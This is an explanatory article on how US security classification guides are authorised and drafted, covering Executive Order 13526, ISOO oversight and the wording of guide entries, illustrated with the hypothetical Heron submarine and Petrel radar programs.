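# Security classification guides: how governments decide which facts about a technology are secret

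## What a classification guide is and who may issue one

A security classification guide is a document in which an authorised official lists which facts about a government program are secret, how secret each one is, and when the secrecy ends. American agencies write guides for weapons, military plans, intelligence work and research projects. People who write reports, contracts or emails about a program look up its facts in the guide and mark their text to match.

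Outsiders rarely see a classification guide. The Department of Defense manual *Original Classification Authority and Writing a Security Classification Guide* (2025) bars the public release of even unclassified guides, because facts that are harmless on their own can together point a reader towards sensitive ones.

The president sets the rules for classification by executive order. *Executive Order 13526* (Obama, 2009) set up a single system for classifying, protecting and declassifying national security information. A later president can replace the order, but none had done so by late 2026. The Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO), part of the US National Archives, oversees the system. Its director wrote on 17 August 2026, in *Reforming the “Court of Last Resort” for Declassification Decisions* (2026), that the order still defines the rules, and ISOO's list of notices, which runs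 to 4 November, includes none about a successor. National Security Council staff began an overhaul in June 2022, but their work in 2024 led to no new policies, according to ISOO's *Fiscal Year 2024 Annual Report to the President of the United States* (2025).

### One entry and its effects

Suppose the Navy is building an unmanned submarine called Heron. On 1 June 2026, the official in charge signs a guide that includes this row:

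| Element of information | Level | Reason | Declassify on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum depth at which Heron can operate | Secret | 1.4(a) | 1 June 2041 |

The row names a kind of fact but doesn't give the depth itself. An engineer who states the depth in a test report marks that paragraph Secret, cites the guide as the source and copies the 2041 declassification date. A contractor who prints the figure on a drawing does the same, as does a budget analyst who mentions it in an email. None of them judges whether disclosure would do harm, because the official has already decided that for everyone. The row doesn't apply to the analyst's email if it leaves the depth out.

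Everyone who follows a classification guide also repeats its mistakes. If an enemy could work out Heron's depth from the hull maker's public catalogue, keeping it secret achieves little, but engineers and analysts will all keep marking the figure Secret until someone corrects the guide.

The official who signed the guide made an original classification decision, meaning she was the first to determine that this information needed protection. She could do so because she is an original classification authority, which means a superior has authorised her in writing to make such decisions. The engineer, the contractor and the analyst are derivative classifiers. They need no such authority because they only apply an existing decision to new documents. Under Obama's order, they must put their name and position on each new document, respect the original decision and copy its markings. A writer who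 draws on several classified sources must use the longest of their secrecy periods.

Most people with a security clearance can classify information derivatively, but few can classify it originally. According to ISOO's *Annual Report to the President* (2023), the overwhelming majority of classification actions are derivative. The system's accuracy therefore depends heavily on a fairly small number of guide entries.

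### Levels, reasons and dates

The order sets three classification levels according to the harm expected from an unauthorised disclosure. The Department of Defense manual gives the department's officials examples for each level.

| Level | Harm that disclosure could reasonably be expected to cause | Examples in the Defense manual |
|---|---|---|
| Confidential | Damage to national security | Obstacles to policy; loss of one or more primary functions |
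| Secret | Serious damage | Disruption of foreign relations; compromise of significant scientific or technological developments |
| Top Secret | Exceptionally grave damage | Armed aggression against the United States or its allies; release of the most advanced technology vital to national security; loss of life |

For a technology, the difference between Secret and Top Secret thus depends on whether a development is "significant" or "vital". The manual offers no way to measure this, and two competent officials could put the same engine at different levels. A guide still requires judgement, but one official makes that judgement once, instead of every writer making it afresh.

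Some protected information falls outside the three levels or carries extra controls. A special access program limits who may see certain classified information more tightly than its level alone would require. Controlled unclassified information (CUI), such as some personal or commercial data, is not classified, but a law, regulation or government-wide policy requires agencies to protect it. Restricted Data, which concerns nuclear weapons and nuclear material, is classified under an act of Congress rather than the order.

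The "1.4(a)" in the Heron row refers to section 1.4 of the order, which lists eight categories of information that officials may classify. Category (a) covers military plans, weapons systems and operations; (b) information from foreign governments; (c) intelligence and cryptology; (d) American foreign relations and activities, including confidential sources; (e) scientific, technological or economic matters that relate to national security; (f) programs to safeguard nuclear materials and facilities; (g) the capabilities and vulnerabilities of systems, installations and plans; and (h) the development, production or use of weapons of mass destruction. The Heron official might also have cited (g). Category (e) is the broadest for a new technology.

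To set the date in the row, the official must also follow a procedure. ISOO's *Classified National Security Information* (2010), the regulation that implements the order, requires her to look first for a date or event less than ten years away on which the information will lose its sensitivity. If she cannot find one, she ordinarily sets the date at ten years. She may choose a later date, up to 25 years from her decision, only if ten years is also unsuitable. Heron's fifteen years fall within this last step. The classification level does not affect the date, because a Top Secret plan may lose its sensitivity within weeks, decades before a Confidential fact does.

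An official may also have secrecy end with an event, such as the end of a mission, but the Defense Department also requires a latest date in case the event never happens. When people use a guide to mark a document, the 25 years run from the document's date.

Two kinds of information can stay secret for up to 75 years: facts that would clearly reveal the identity of a confidential human source, and key design concepts of weapons of mass destruction. An agency can ask the Interagency Security Classification Appeals Panel (ISCAP), a body of senior officials and experts, for other exemptions and can then write them into its guides. ISOO (2025) issued binding instructions on how to do that. ISOO (2026) restated in August that all other records of permanent historical value are automatically declassified at 25 years, whether or not anybody has reviewed them.

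The limit is weaker in practice than it looks. According to ISOO, agencies reviewed about 438 million pages for automatic declassification in fiscal year 2022. They declassified 18 percent in full, exempted 30 percent, and did neither with just over half. Mark Bradley, then ISOO's director, advised the president to end the automatic system because it could not keep up with the paper backlog or the growing volume of digital records. He thought most of those records would probably never be declassified.

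### The conditions for classifying anything

All of the following conditions must hold before the official can write the Heron row. The order sets the first four, and the Defense manual adds the last for Defense officials.

- The person deciding is an original classification authority.
- The government owns or controls the information, or it was the government, or someone working for it, that produced it.
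- The information belongs to at least one of the eight categories in section 1.4.
- The official determines that unauthorised disclosure could reasonably be expected to damage national security, and she can identify or describe the damage.
- No other original classification authority has already classified the information.

The condition about ownership and control excludes much of what private people and companies discover on their own, including AI research done without the government, but it does cover contractors' work. When a contractor or grantee produces something that seems to need classification, Obama's order requires that person to protect it as if it were classified and promptly send it to the agency with the relevant expertise and authority. The agency then has 30 days to decide whether to classify it.

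Under the ISOO regulation, an official need not write down a description of the damage when she classifies a fact. She must only be able to supply one later if somebody challenges the decision or demands access to the information. The Defense manual lists more occasions when its officials should be ready with a written account, including court proceedings, damage assessments and Freedom of Information Act requests. An official can therefore leave her reasoning unrecorded for years, and she may have moved to another post by the time anyone asks for it.

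The rule against a second decision is meant to keep classification consistent. If the Navy calls a sonar's range Secret and the Air Force, which uses the same component, calls it Confidential, people in the two services will mark identical sentences differently. Defense officials must therefore search the Defense Technical Information Center's index of existing guides before they classify anything. Organisations must register even guides too sensitive for the center to store.

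If there is significant doubt about whether information needs classification, officials may not classify it, and if the doubt is about the level, they must choose the lower one. However, the order treats unauthorised disclosure of information from foreign governments as damaging without further proof. The rule on doubt creates no right that anyone can enforce in court, so compliance depends on officials' own restraint and on review inside the government.

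Whatever category information falls into, an official may not classify it, or keep it classified, to hide lawbreaking, inefficiency or administrative error. She also may not do so to spare a person or an agency embarrassment, to restrain competition, or to hold back material that needs no protection. These prohibitions concern motive, and an official may have several motives at once. The report of a failed test might embarrass Heron's managers and also expose a weakness that an enemy could use, and the official may still classify it because of the weakness. She need not write down the expected damage at the time, so a reader who suspects that she meant to spare the managers will have little evidence to check.

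Basic scientific research information is also exempt from classification unless it clearly relates to national security. This exemption protects a mathematician working on a question with no evident military use, but it offers much less protection in fields where basic results are quickly applied to weapons or codebreaking, because category (e) then gives an official a reason to classify those results.

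A leak does not declassify information. If a newspaper prints Heron's depth, the figure stays Secret, and the engineer must keep marking it that way until an official with the proper authority declassifies it. Defense officials must, however, reconsider the classification after a compromise, and they may conclude that further protection is unrealistic.

### Who holds the authority

The president and vice president hold original classification authority, as do agency heads and other officials whom the president designates. ISOO records a separate presidential order designating these officials, issued on the same day as Executive Order 13526. The president, vice president and these officials can delegate their authority, and only they can confer authority to classify at the Top Secret level. An agency's senior official for classification can confer Secret or Confidential authority if the agency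 head has given that official Top Secret authority. Each delegation must be in writing and identify the holder by name or position, and the agency must report it to ISOO. Anyone with authority at one level can also classify at lower levels.

The head of an agency that has no original classification authority must request it by sending a justification to the director of the Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO). The director has 30 days to forward the request to the president with a recommendation.

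Delegations should be as few as the work allows, and each holder must have a "demonstrable and continuing need". The Department of Defense approves a request for new authority only if no higher official in the same chain of command could meet the need by issuing or revising a guide, and only if the candidate has the expertise to decide well. Somebody at least one level above the candidate must endorse the request. A deputy formally standing in for an absent authority may also use the power, after the same training.

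Original authorities must take training every calendar year, including on how to avoid classifying too much. Those who miss it lose their authority until they complete it, unless a senior official grants a waiver. Derivative classifiers need training every two years. In its fiscal year 2024 inspections, ISOO found four agencies that could not prove that all their original authorities had taken the annual course.

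In that year 19 agencies reported 1,661 original authorities, 694 of them at the Top Secret level, 963 at Secret and 4 at Confidential. ISOO's *2000 Annual Report* listed 4,130, but the number has stopped falling. ISOO counted 1,651 for fiscal year 2021 and 1,638 for 2022.

ISOO thinks many of the remaining holders do not need the power. At one agency, its inspectors met several who had not classified or declassified anything in over a decade, and at another, four had not done so in nearly fifteen years. Bradley also concluded from the handful of authorities at the Confidential level that the government should abolish that level. The count is weak evidence for this, since every Secret and Top Secret authority can also classify at Confidential. His stronger argument is that many close allies manage with two levels and the United States could too.

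### Why agencies must write guides

Section 2.2 of the order requires agencies with original classification authority to prepare guides, so that derivative classification is correct and uniform. Without one, Heron's engineer would have to find an older document that gives the depth and copy its marking, or ask the official each time. The analyst might find a different document and reach a different answer. A precise guide also lets the Department of Defense spend its security budget on information that needs protection, and makes the rest easier to share. The department's officials must issue guides as early in a program as is practical. When a decision cannot wait for a new or revised guide, they may record it in a memorandum, but they must move it into a guide within a year.

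The official who approves a guide, personally and in writing, must have original classification authority at the highest level in the guide. The official must also be responsible for the program or supervise the information, unless they are the agency's senior official for classification. If one row of the Heron guide were Top Secret and the rest Secret, an official with only Secret authority could not approve the guide. Staff may draft the rows and recommend levels, but they may not make the final decisions, even in the Defense Department, where they take the same yearly training as officials with original authority.

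Section 2001.15 of the ISOO regulation requires a guide to identify the original authority, give a level for each element of information, and fix a date or event for declassification, among other things. Many guides do not meet these requirements. When ISOO examined 66 of them line by line in fiscal year 2022, 35 percent failed the requirement on levels, ten did not properly name the responsible authority or lacked a signature, and eight had faulty declassification instructions. In 2024 ISOO looked at nine more, from the Departments of Commerce and State and the military research agency DARPA, and found fault with eight. Nine guides are too few to show that the problem has got worse. But three of the nine had faults that defeat the purpose of a guide, because they gave no specific reasons for classification or left so much open that users had to make the decision themselves.

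The latest government-wide count dates from fiscal year 2022, when agencies cut their guides from 2,460 to 2,116 by cancelling or merging them. A decade earlier, they had reviewed 3,103 guides and cancelled or consolidated 869, according to infoDOCKET's *NARA's Information Security Oversight Office Releases Report on Classification Guidance Reviews* (2012). That would have left 2,234, fewer than the 2,460 they had before the 2022 cuts, so agencies either wrote new guides in the meantime or counted differently.

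The Department of Defense's *Fiscal Year 2022 Fundamental Classification Guidance Review* found that 11 of the 44 defence organisations with original classification authority had no guides. At one agency that did have a guide, ISOO's inspectors found that it met the requirements, but none of the employees they interviewed used it or knew that it existed.

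## Deciding which facts to classify

Before writing a guide, an official must identify which facts about the program give the country an advantage that secrecy can preserve. In its 2025 manual, the Department of Defense tells drafters to establish what others already know about the technology and then work out what the program adds. A 1999 department handbook sets out the same steps in nearly the same words.

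Suppose the Navy is building a coastal radar called Petrel to detect missiles that fly a few metres above the sea. Waves also reflect radar signals, so existing radars lose these missiles in storms. Petrel's engineers have found a way to tell a missile's echo from a wave's, even in rough weather.

### The state of the art

The drafters must learn four things about the field:

- what people at home and abroad have published
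- what Americans know but have not published, some of which may be classified
- what friendly and unfriendly countries know but have not published
- how much foreigners know about the unpublished American work

Petrel's drafters can learn about published work from journals and foreign manufacturers' catalogues, and about unpublished American work by asking other laboratories in the country. They depend on intelligence reports to learn about unpublished work abroad and whether any foreign navy has heard of Petrel's method. The manual therefore tells them to consult intelligence specialists as well as technical ones.

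Classifying a method would protect nothing if a foreign company already advertises it. The decision is harder if one rival has the method but keeps it secret. Arvin Quist, a classification officer at the Oak Ridge nuclear site, gives an example in the chapter *Information-Disclosure Risks and Benefits* of his handbook, *Security Classification of Information* (1993). The Soviet Union had long ago mastered some ways of enriching uranium, he wrote, but the United States still kept its own techniques secret because countries without nuclear weapons would have gained a great deal from them. A drafter therefore has to ask which rivals lack the information, even when the most advanced one has it.

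### Four kinds of fact

Next, the drafters ask what advantage the program as a whole gives the United States. The manual lists eleven possible sources of advantage. Two of them, the government's interest in a technology and its possession of one, involve no technical detail. Most of the others concern how well the technology works or how to make it.

| Kind of fact | Example from Petrel | What a rival could learn |
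|---|---|---|
| Interest | The Navy is paying for research on echoes from storm waves | Where to look, or which weakness the Navy wants to fix |
| Possession | The Navy has a radar that works in storms | That the problem has a solution |
| Performance | The distance at which Petrel detects a missile in a storm | What to match, and which limits to exploit |
| Design and manufacture | How Petrel separates the echoes | How to save time and money |

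A guide can classify one fact about a technology and allow another to be released. For instance, the Navy might announce that it has a storm-proof radar but keep the radar's range secret.

The fact that a technology works can be the most useful thing for a foreign government to learn about it. A foreign laboratory that has tried and failed to find missiles in storms in three different ways may conclude that nobody can do it and move its engineers to other work. If it learns that the Americans have succeeded, it knows that its own approach is at fault and that more money could fix it. In a 1982 passage that Quist quotes, a National Academy of Sciences panel judged that knowing a technology exists probably matters more than knowing its design details, because other governments can then start their own programs with confidence.

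Frank Spedding, a chemist who had worked on the atomic bomb, disagreed. In 1949 he said the real secret was the scientific and industrial know-how needed to carry out the work on a large scale. Either view can be right, depending on the technology. Proof of success helps a rival most when doubt is holding it back, and much less when the rival already believes in the idea but can't build the factory. Quist also cites a warhead for attacking hardened structures, which cost the United States about $10 million to develop. By one estimate, an adversary who knew the successful approach could have developed it for about $2 million. The estimate doesn't show how much an adversary would have saved by knowing only that the warhead worked.

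Hiding a weapon's existence also keeps it from deterring enemies. Drafters following the manual consider whether to publicise a system's performance as a show of force or hide it so that enemies do not learn its weaknesses.

### The ten analyses

An appendix to the manual breaks the search for advantages into ten analyses, each with its own set of questions. The table condenses them.

| Analysis | Main question for the drafter |
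|---|---|
| Performance or capability | What does this do better, faster or cheaper than anything like it, and how would the details help an enemy? |
| Uniqueness | What does only the United States know? |
| Technological lead time | How much sooner could someone get this far if they knew the details? |
| Surprise | What would the country gain by using this unexpectedly, and when will that gain end? |
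| Vulnerabilities and weaknesses | Where can this fail, and how would knowing that help someone defeat it? |
| Specifications | Would the size, weight, shape or materials give away the source of the advantage? |
| Critical elements | What really makes this work? |
| Manufacturing technology | Which production methods are new, and does the product depend on them? |
| Associations | Would a link to other people, companies, programs or public facts give something away? |
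| Ability to protect | Can classification keep this secret, for how long, and would another safeguard do as well? |

The answers produce only candidates for classification, which must still meet the legal conditions for classifying anything.

#### Uniqueness

In *Subjective and Objective Secrets*, Quist distinguishes subjective secrets from objective ones. Subjective secrets last as long as their owners guard them. An invasion date is an example, because planners chose it and an enemy can learn it only through a spy or a leak. Objective secrets are facts of nature, or techniques based on them, and they last only until competent people elsewhere discover them.

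Quist took the distinction between subjective and objective secrets from the physicist Louis Ridenour, who explained it to a Senate committee in 1946. Ridenour said that if he thought of a number and kept it to himself, nobody could find it out. If he refused to reveal how much uranium a bomb needs, others would just have to work it out themselves. Petrel's deployment date is a subjective secret, and the Navy can change it after a leak. Its method is an objective secret because it depends on how waves reflect radar, which the Navy can't change.

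For objective secrets, the drafter therefore needs to know how much work a rival would have to do. Quist knew of only one numerical rule, from the Manhattan Project, the wartime program that built the atomic bomb. Its leaders allowed publication of anything that 15 competent scientists, no more than five of them senior, could discover in a well-equipped college laboratory within a year. Quist turned this into a threshold of 15 scientist-years. He thought it still suitable in 1993, mainly because nobody had overruled it, and he gives no evidence that 15 is the right number. The rule assumes that the principles are already known and only fairly routine work remains. It suits Petrel's antenna mount, which six engineers could design in six months (three person-years), but is less suitable for the new method because a rival might not know where to start.

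#### Lead time

Quist defines lead time as the period during which a government keeps information about a weapon system from an adversary. He measures it against how long the information would have taken to reach the adversary without classification. Lead time ends when the adversary discovers the information independently, someone reveals it by accident or on purpose, or the government declassifies it.

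Defense drafters estimate the value of secrecy by asking how long the program took to reach its current stage and how much sooner it could have got there if it had known the details. Petrel took five years. If its engineers think they could have finished in two had they known the method at the start, publishing the method would save an equally capable rival about three years, or less if the rival had already worked out part of it. Publishing the antenna mount's drawings might save a few months. Drafters can use even rough estimates like these to decide which fact to protect.

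The drafters must also estimate how long the secret will hold, and experienced people have disagreed widely about this. In 1970 a task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Defense Department, thought classified information was unlikely to stay secure for five years and more likely to get out within one. Vannevar Bush, who led American military research in the Second World War, said the facts contradicted such claims. He cited a method of detecting submarines that the United States had worked on for years and kept secret until it was needed in the war. Neither is good evidence of how often secrets last, since the task force's figures were a judgement rather than a count of cases, and Bush's example was a single success.

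Secrecy also slows the country that imposes it. According to Quist, the general opinion was that a government should classify a technology when its country is far ahead, and leave the technology open when the country is slightly ahead, level or slightly behind, because its own scientists then need to move fast. A Defense Department panel on export controls took a similar view in 1976, concluding that controls could preserve a long lead, especially one from a revolutionary advance, but had little lasting effect when both sides were improving a mature technology step by step.

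The Defense Department had adopted, or at least seriously considered, nearly the opposite policy in 1971. It would have left research unclassified in fields where the United States led the world and needed to keep its lead, in the hope that openness would attract more researchers and speed up progress. The two policies rest on different assumptions about whether secrecy delays rivals more than it delays American research. Keeping Petrel's method secret for three years would not be worthwhile if it also kept American engineers from using the method in a better radar for four years.

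#### Associations

A chip that anyone can buy from a catalogue sets Petrel's frequency. The manual forbids officials to classify an ordinary commercial product, even one that a secret weapon can't work without, unless somebody has modified it to perform differently. But officials may classify the product's association with the weapon, and the manual gives frequency-controlling circuits as an example. Petrel's chip works only in one narrow band, so anyone who learned that the radar contains it would know which frequencies to jam. The fact that Petrel uses this chip can therefore be Secret, even though the chip and its data sheet are unclassified.

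Associations can turn up far from the engineering documents. In *Classification of Associations of Information*, Quist describes several ways in which routine records can expose a secret:

- A delivery note shows a part going to a factory whose only product is one classified component.
- A visitor log shows that a specialist in one narrow field came to a classified site.
- A distribution list shows that the manager of a secret project received an otherwise ordinary report.
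- Measurements of air, soil or groundwater show that a plant uses a chemical nobody was supposed to connect with it.

Whether a purchase order reveals a secret depends on the context. A factory that makes many products can order a part openly, because the order doesn't show which product the part is for. The drafter also has to consider what is already public. Quist explains that the United States may keep a fact classified after another country publishes it, because an American publication would link the fact to the program that found it and so reveal the fact's military use.

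This reasoning could justify classifying almost any record, since almost any record could help someone guess something. A careful drafter would therefore name the secret that an association reveals, which for Petrel's chip is the radar's frequency band. If she can't name one, she has no reason to classify the association.

#### Ability to protect

A fact may be valuable but not worth classifying because nobody can keep it secret. The Center for Development of Security Excellence's *Original Classification Authority Desktop Reference* (2012), a training aid for Defense officials, allows classification only if there is a reasonable possibility of protecting the information.

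In a model by Quist, the probability that classified information reaches an adversary rises in proportion to the number of people who know it. The risk from overheard conversations between colleagues also seems to rise with the square of that number, because each person has more colleagues to talk to, so doubling the number could quadruple the risk. The model rests on estimates, but it gives drafters a reason to ask who will need each fact. Twenty engineers may know how Petrel separates echoes, while hundreds of technicians will open the cabinet and see the chip.

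Using a technology can also reveal secrets about it. Once Petrel is switched on at the coast, foreign ships can measure its frequency, so hiding the chip no longer achieves much. The method is harder to work out from the signal. Quist notes that much of the information about a weapon can be declassified at deployment because using the weapon reveals it.

The last question is whether another form of protection would work as well as classification. Export controls can keep technical drawings from foreign buyers without requiring every machinist to have a security clearance. Controlled unclassified information (CUI) rules can protect a supplier's commercial data.

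### Six facts about Petrel

After going through the analyses, the drafters might recommend these decisions:

| Fact | Decision | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| How Petrel separates missile echoes from wave echoes | Secret | Apparently only the United States knows, and disclosure could save a rival about three years |
| That Petrel uses a particular catalogue chip | Secret until first deployment, or 2036 at the latest | The association reveals which frequencies to jam |
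| Drawings of the antenna mount | CUI | A competent company could design one within months, but export law restricts the drawings |
| The price that the antenna's maker quoted in confidence | CUI | It reveals nothing about performance, but the law protects the maker's commercial data |
| That the Navy is building a coastal radar against low-flying missiles | Open | Other navies have such radars, and the news may deter an attack |
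| The chip's published specifications | Open | It is an unmodified commercial product |

A full guide would have many more rows, including one for Petrel's performance in storms. The unclassified row on the radar's existence doesn't mention storms, because mentioning them would tell rivals that the harder problem has a solution.

Several of these decisions depend on facts that could change. If a foreign journal published the method, the drafters would have to reconsider whether keeping it secret still protected anything. If the Navy had the chip altered to cover a wider band, the altered chip could be classified.

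### Estimates that nobody can check

The most important entries in the Petrel table depend on estimates of what foreigners know and what they would do if they knew more. Officials often have poor information about both. In 2003 the GAO, which audits the government for Congress, found that the CIA risk assessments meant to inform decisions on releasing advanced weapons to foreign countries were often outdated or did not exist. Those decisions require much the same knowledge of foreign capabilities as classification does. The *Technology Transfer Net Assessment Workshop Report*, from a Defense Department workshop, concluded that American firms often have the best information about which technologies are critical and what their foreign competitors can do.

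Quist was more optimistic about estimating what a secret would cost an adversary to discover. He thought this should not be hard, because most advanced nations were about as advanced as the United States and would spend about as much as it had. But this assumes how advanced the adversary is, which is part of what the drafter is trying to find out. Quist says elsewhere in the chapter that finding this out requires intelligence about the adversary's starting point.

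Predictions of harm can also be too confident. The Stimson Center's *Balancing Secrecy and Oversight*, which argues for more openness about arms transfers, points out that advance warning of a new capability doesn't necessarily make it easy for opponents to counter, because countermeasures take time to develop. Petrel's drafters should therefore ask how quickly an enemy could build a jammer for the chip's band, rather than assume that a leak would immediately make the radar useless.

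Experience does little to correct these estimates, because the official rarely learns which of her decisions were wrong. If the Navy classifies Petrel's method and no rival copies it for ten years, the secrecy may have worked, or nobody may have wanted such a radar. If the Navy publishes the method and a rival builds a similar radar, the rival might have discovered the method anyway.

She also bears little of the burden of secrecy. Classifying a fact needlessly mostly hurts the program, while she is responsible if she leaves a fact open and an enemy uses it. Quist gives an example from the 1960s in which a contractor with security clearance charged about $1,800 for a piece of hardware that an uncleared one would have supplied for $854 or less. Secrecy also causes delays while people wait for clearances, and errors go unnoticed because few outside experts are allowed to review the work. None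 of the ten analyses includes a question about the added expense, delays or errors.

Quist wanted officials to weigh the risks of disclosing a fact against the benefits, which included faster progress, lower costs, commercial use and better public debate. President Reagan's classification order, in force when Quist wrote, did not require this, but he reported that people who made classification decisions generally did it in practice. The Center for Development of Security Excellence likewise told Defense officials to consider whether too much classification would hamper people who need the information. An official who follows this advice may decide not to classify a fact even though disclosing it would do some harm.

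Defenders of the system can answer that officials are not free to classify on a hunch, because they must be able to describe the damage for each entry and may have to defend that description years later. The Defense manual now also calls for each classified row in a Defense guide to include short statements of the damage that disclosure would cause, why the information is valuable, and what people may say about it in unclassified settings.

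Written reasons for classifying information make bad decisions easier to find. Quist held that if an official can give only a vague reason, or none, the information probably should not be classified. In 1970 the Defense Department named the lack of a specific rationale as one of three major causes of overclassification.

A written reason can still be too general to test. One of the manual's examples of a damage statement is that adversaries would adopt similar technologies and adjust their methods of concealment. That could justify classifying almost any technical advance. For Petrel's method, a better statement would be that no other navy appears to have it and that disclosure could save a rival about three years. A reviewer who later found the method in a foreign journal would then know the original reason no longer held.

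## Writing the entries of a guide

Once the official has decided which facts about Petrel are secret, the drafters must describe each one so that strangers can recognise it in a report or an email. The Department of Defense requires every guide to have the same parts in the same order: a cover, a foreword, general instructions and then the classification tables. Its *Instructions for Developing Security Classification Guides* (2013), which the current manual replaced, only recommended a format.

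### The pages before the tables

The cover gives the guide's title, its date of issue and the date of its last review. It also carries a distribution statement specifying who may receive the guide, and an export-control warning if one applies. The title should be unclassified and begin with its most significant words. The department rejects titles that consist only of a system's name or an acronym, so a guide could be called "Petrel Coastal Radar Security Classification Guide" but not just "Petrel".

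In the foreword, the drafters briefly describe the radar, cite the authority for the classification decisions, name any guide this one replaces and explain how the office will make interim changes. The original classification authority signs the foreword. If a reorganisation later gives the guide to a different official, that official must review and sign it too.

The general instructions begin with the guide's purpose and scope. The scope paragraph specifies who must follow the guide, such as whether the Petrel guide applies to the antenna maker's staff or only to the Navy's own people. The instructions also name an office that answers questions, give its phone number and email address, describe how to challenge an entry, and explain each column of the tables. A paragraph on operations security covers the everyday precautions that keep an enemy from piecing together a program's secrets from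 unclassified details.

Two further paragraphs deal with people outside the program. One covers public release. In the sample wording from 2013, an unclassified entry doesn't authorise anyone to release the information, and every proposed disclosure must be reviewed. This paragraph matters because readers easily take "Unclassified" to mean "free to publish". An engineer who wants to show the shape of Petrel's antenna at a conference must ask first, even if the guide lists the shape as Unclassified.

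The other paragraph explains how to share information with foreign governments. The 2013 sample adds that if a country with which the department has a reciprocal procurement agreement is interested in the program, officials should review what they could disclose to that country before they invite bids. If the program is too sensitive for any foreign participation, the paragraph should make that clear.

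### One entry, column by column

The classification tables have seven columns. Under every classified row, the drafters add three short statements, labelled "Value", "Damage" and "Unclassified". They might fill in the entry for the chip that sets Petrel's frequency as follows.

| Part of the entry | What belongs there | Petrel's entry |
|---|---|---|
| Element of information | The specific fact or kind of fact | Make or model of the part that sets Petrel's operating frequency |
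| Classification | A single level, "Unclassified" or "CUI" | Secret |
| Reason | The category in section 1.4 of the executive order | 1.4(a), 1.4(g) |
| Declassification date | A date, or an event with a latest date | First deployment or 1 October 2036, whichever is sooner |
| Dissemination controls | Extra limits on who may receive the information | NOFORN (not releasable to foreign nationals) |
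| CUI | The category of controlled unclassified information, if the element is unclassified | Blank |
| Remarks | Anything else the reader needs | The part's published data sheet is Unclassified |
| Value | Why the information needs protection | The part works in only one narrow band, so it reveals Petrel's frequencies |
| Damage | What disclosure could reasonably be expected to cause | An enemy could have a jammer ready before Petrel enters service |
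| Unclassified | How a writer may refer to the subject openly | Petrel contains some commercial electronic parts |

The element doesn't name the chip. If the drafters had included its model number, the row would have revealed the secret, and the whole guide would have had to be classified Secret. Careful wording is worth the effort because an unclassified guide can go to people without clearances, such as the clerk who orders parts.

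Numbers in an entry can also reveal secret information. In 2013, the Department of Defense advised drafters to name a characteristic, such as range or speed, without giving its value. An entry that makes every range above a certain figure secret may have to be secret itself, because the figure hints at what the weapon can do.

But wording can also be too abstract. The row won't help a technician who doesn't know which of Petrel's parts sets the frequency. The department tells the issuing office to consult technical experts, likely users and the local security office while writing the guide. For the chip, the drafters could show the row to a few technicians and ask them to point to the part it describes.

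Events often make better declassification instructions than dates because they can be tied to the reason for secrecy. In one of the 2013 samples, the date of a shipment becomes Confidential when officials decide to ship and is declassified when the cargo is unloaded, with a fixed date as a backstop. In another, a system's maximum speed drops from Secret to Confidential once the system is ready for operations. According to ISOO (2025), if ISCAP has approved an exemption from the 25-year limit for use in the guide, a new document can be classified from the start for as long as the exemption allows.

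The dissemination column adds limits on access beyond those set by the classification level. A British officer with a Secret clearance may read some American Secret documents, but not the paragraph about Petrel's chip, because that paragraph is marked NOFORN. If the Navy wanted British engineers to work on the radar, the drafters could instead mark the row as releasable to Britain.

Of the three statements, "Unclassified" probably saves readers the most time. The budget analyst who has to mention Petrel's electronics in an unclassified document can use the approved wording instead of writing her own. If the drafters enter "N/A" there, nobody may address the classified item in an unclassified document.

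The approved wording can be very bland. One of the Department of Defense's sample rows protects intelligence methods more advanced than those of universities and companies. Its open version says that the agency seeks to use new technologies, which would be true of almost any agency, so readers learn almost nothing from it.

Outside the Defense Department, the three statements are optional. *Developing and Using Security Classification Guides* (2018), a handbook for the whole executive branch from the National Archives' Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO), uses the same seven columns. It tells drafters to consider value, damage and open wording even if they leave the statements out of the finished guide.

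### Why each entry has only one level

Suppose the first draft of the Petrel guide contains this row:

| Element of information | Classification |
|---|---|
| Petrel's detection performance | Unclassified to Secret |

An engineer then writes in a test report: "In March, Petrel detected the target at 24 kilometres in calm water." Following the guide, she marks the sentence Unclassified because the test was routine and the sentence has nothing to do with storms. A security officer, also following the guide, copies the sentence into a briefing and marks it Secret because a detection distance is clearly a measure of performance and Secret is the safest choice.

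The drafters can replace the row with three:

| Element of information | Classification |
|---|---|
| That Petrel detects low-flying missiles in calm seas, without any distance | Unclassified |
| The distance at which Petrel detects a missile in calm seas | Confidential |
| That Petrel detects missiles in storms, with or without a distance | Secret |

The two readers now agree.

| Version of the guide | Engineer's marking | Security officer's marking |
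|---|---|---|
| One row with a range | Unclassified | Secret |
| Three rows with one level each | Confidential | Confidential |

Under the first version, the engineer could have emailed the distance to someone without a clearance, while the officer would have withheld it from colleagues cleared only for Confidential information. The Department of Defense says it requires detail because readers otherwise make their own interpretations and classify too much or too little. It therefore bans ranges such as "Unclassified to Secret" and the phrase "at a minimum", which sets the lowest level but leaves the reader to decide how much higher to go.

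The ban on ranges of classification levels is new. In 2013 the Department of Defense allowed a range if the drafters spelled out exactly when each level applied. One of its sample rows lists a system's maximum altitude as "U or C", with a remark that the general statement "in excess of 50,000 feet" is Unclassified and anything more specific is Confidential. The National Archives handbook still permits ranges on the same condition.

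A range with a complete explanation contains the same information as separate rows and takes up less space. The case for the ban is that a hurried drafter may enter the range and forget the explanation, and a hurried reader may look at the level and skip the remarks. With separate rows, the drafter has to decide where one level ends and the next begins. A single value in each cell should also suit the machine-readable guides that the department is developing.

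An entry can have a single level and still be unclear. The handbook includes a training exercise in which readers use a seven-row guide to mark the story of the three little pigs. The guide lists the project's name as Unclassified and the methods used to destroy houses as Secret. Yet the answer key marks the title as Secret, although it consists only of the project's name. It also marks a paragraph as Unclassified, although the paragraph describes the wolf blowing a house down.

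These may be careless mistakes in a light-hearted exercise, but they come from the office that oversees the classification system, and they concern a one-page story that everybody knows. Engineers using a real guide deal with longer documents and less familiar facts. The entry on methods would be clearer if it stated whether blowing counts as one.

### What is not classified

When a fact is missing from a guide, a reader can't tell whether the official judged it harmless or nobody thought of it. If the tables omit the price of Petrel's antenna, a cautious analyst will probably mark the price Secret, and a less cautious one will put it in an open spreadsheet.

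The Department of Defense therefore now requires the tables to list unclassified items too. Its 2013 manual only advised drafters to do so when it would reassure users that nobody had left the items out by accident. The government-wide regulation, which FindLaw reproduces, requires agencies to specify unclassified items only "when useful".

Drafters can't list every harmless fact about a radar. Unclassified rows help most when they lie close to a secret, where readers are likeliest to go wrong. Two of the 2013 samples do this well:

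- The standard characteristics of a commercial radio receiver are Unclassified, but its use in the weapon is Secret.
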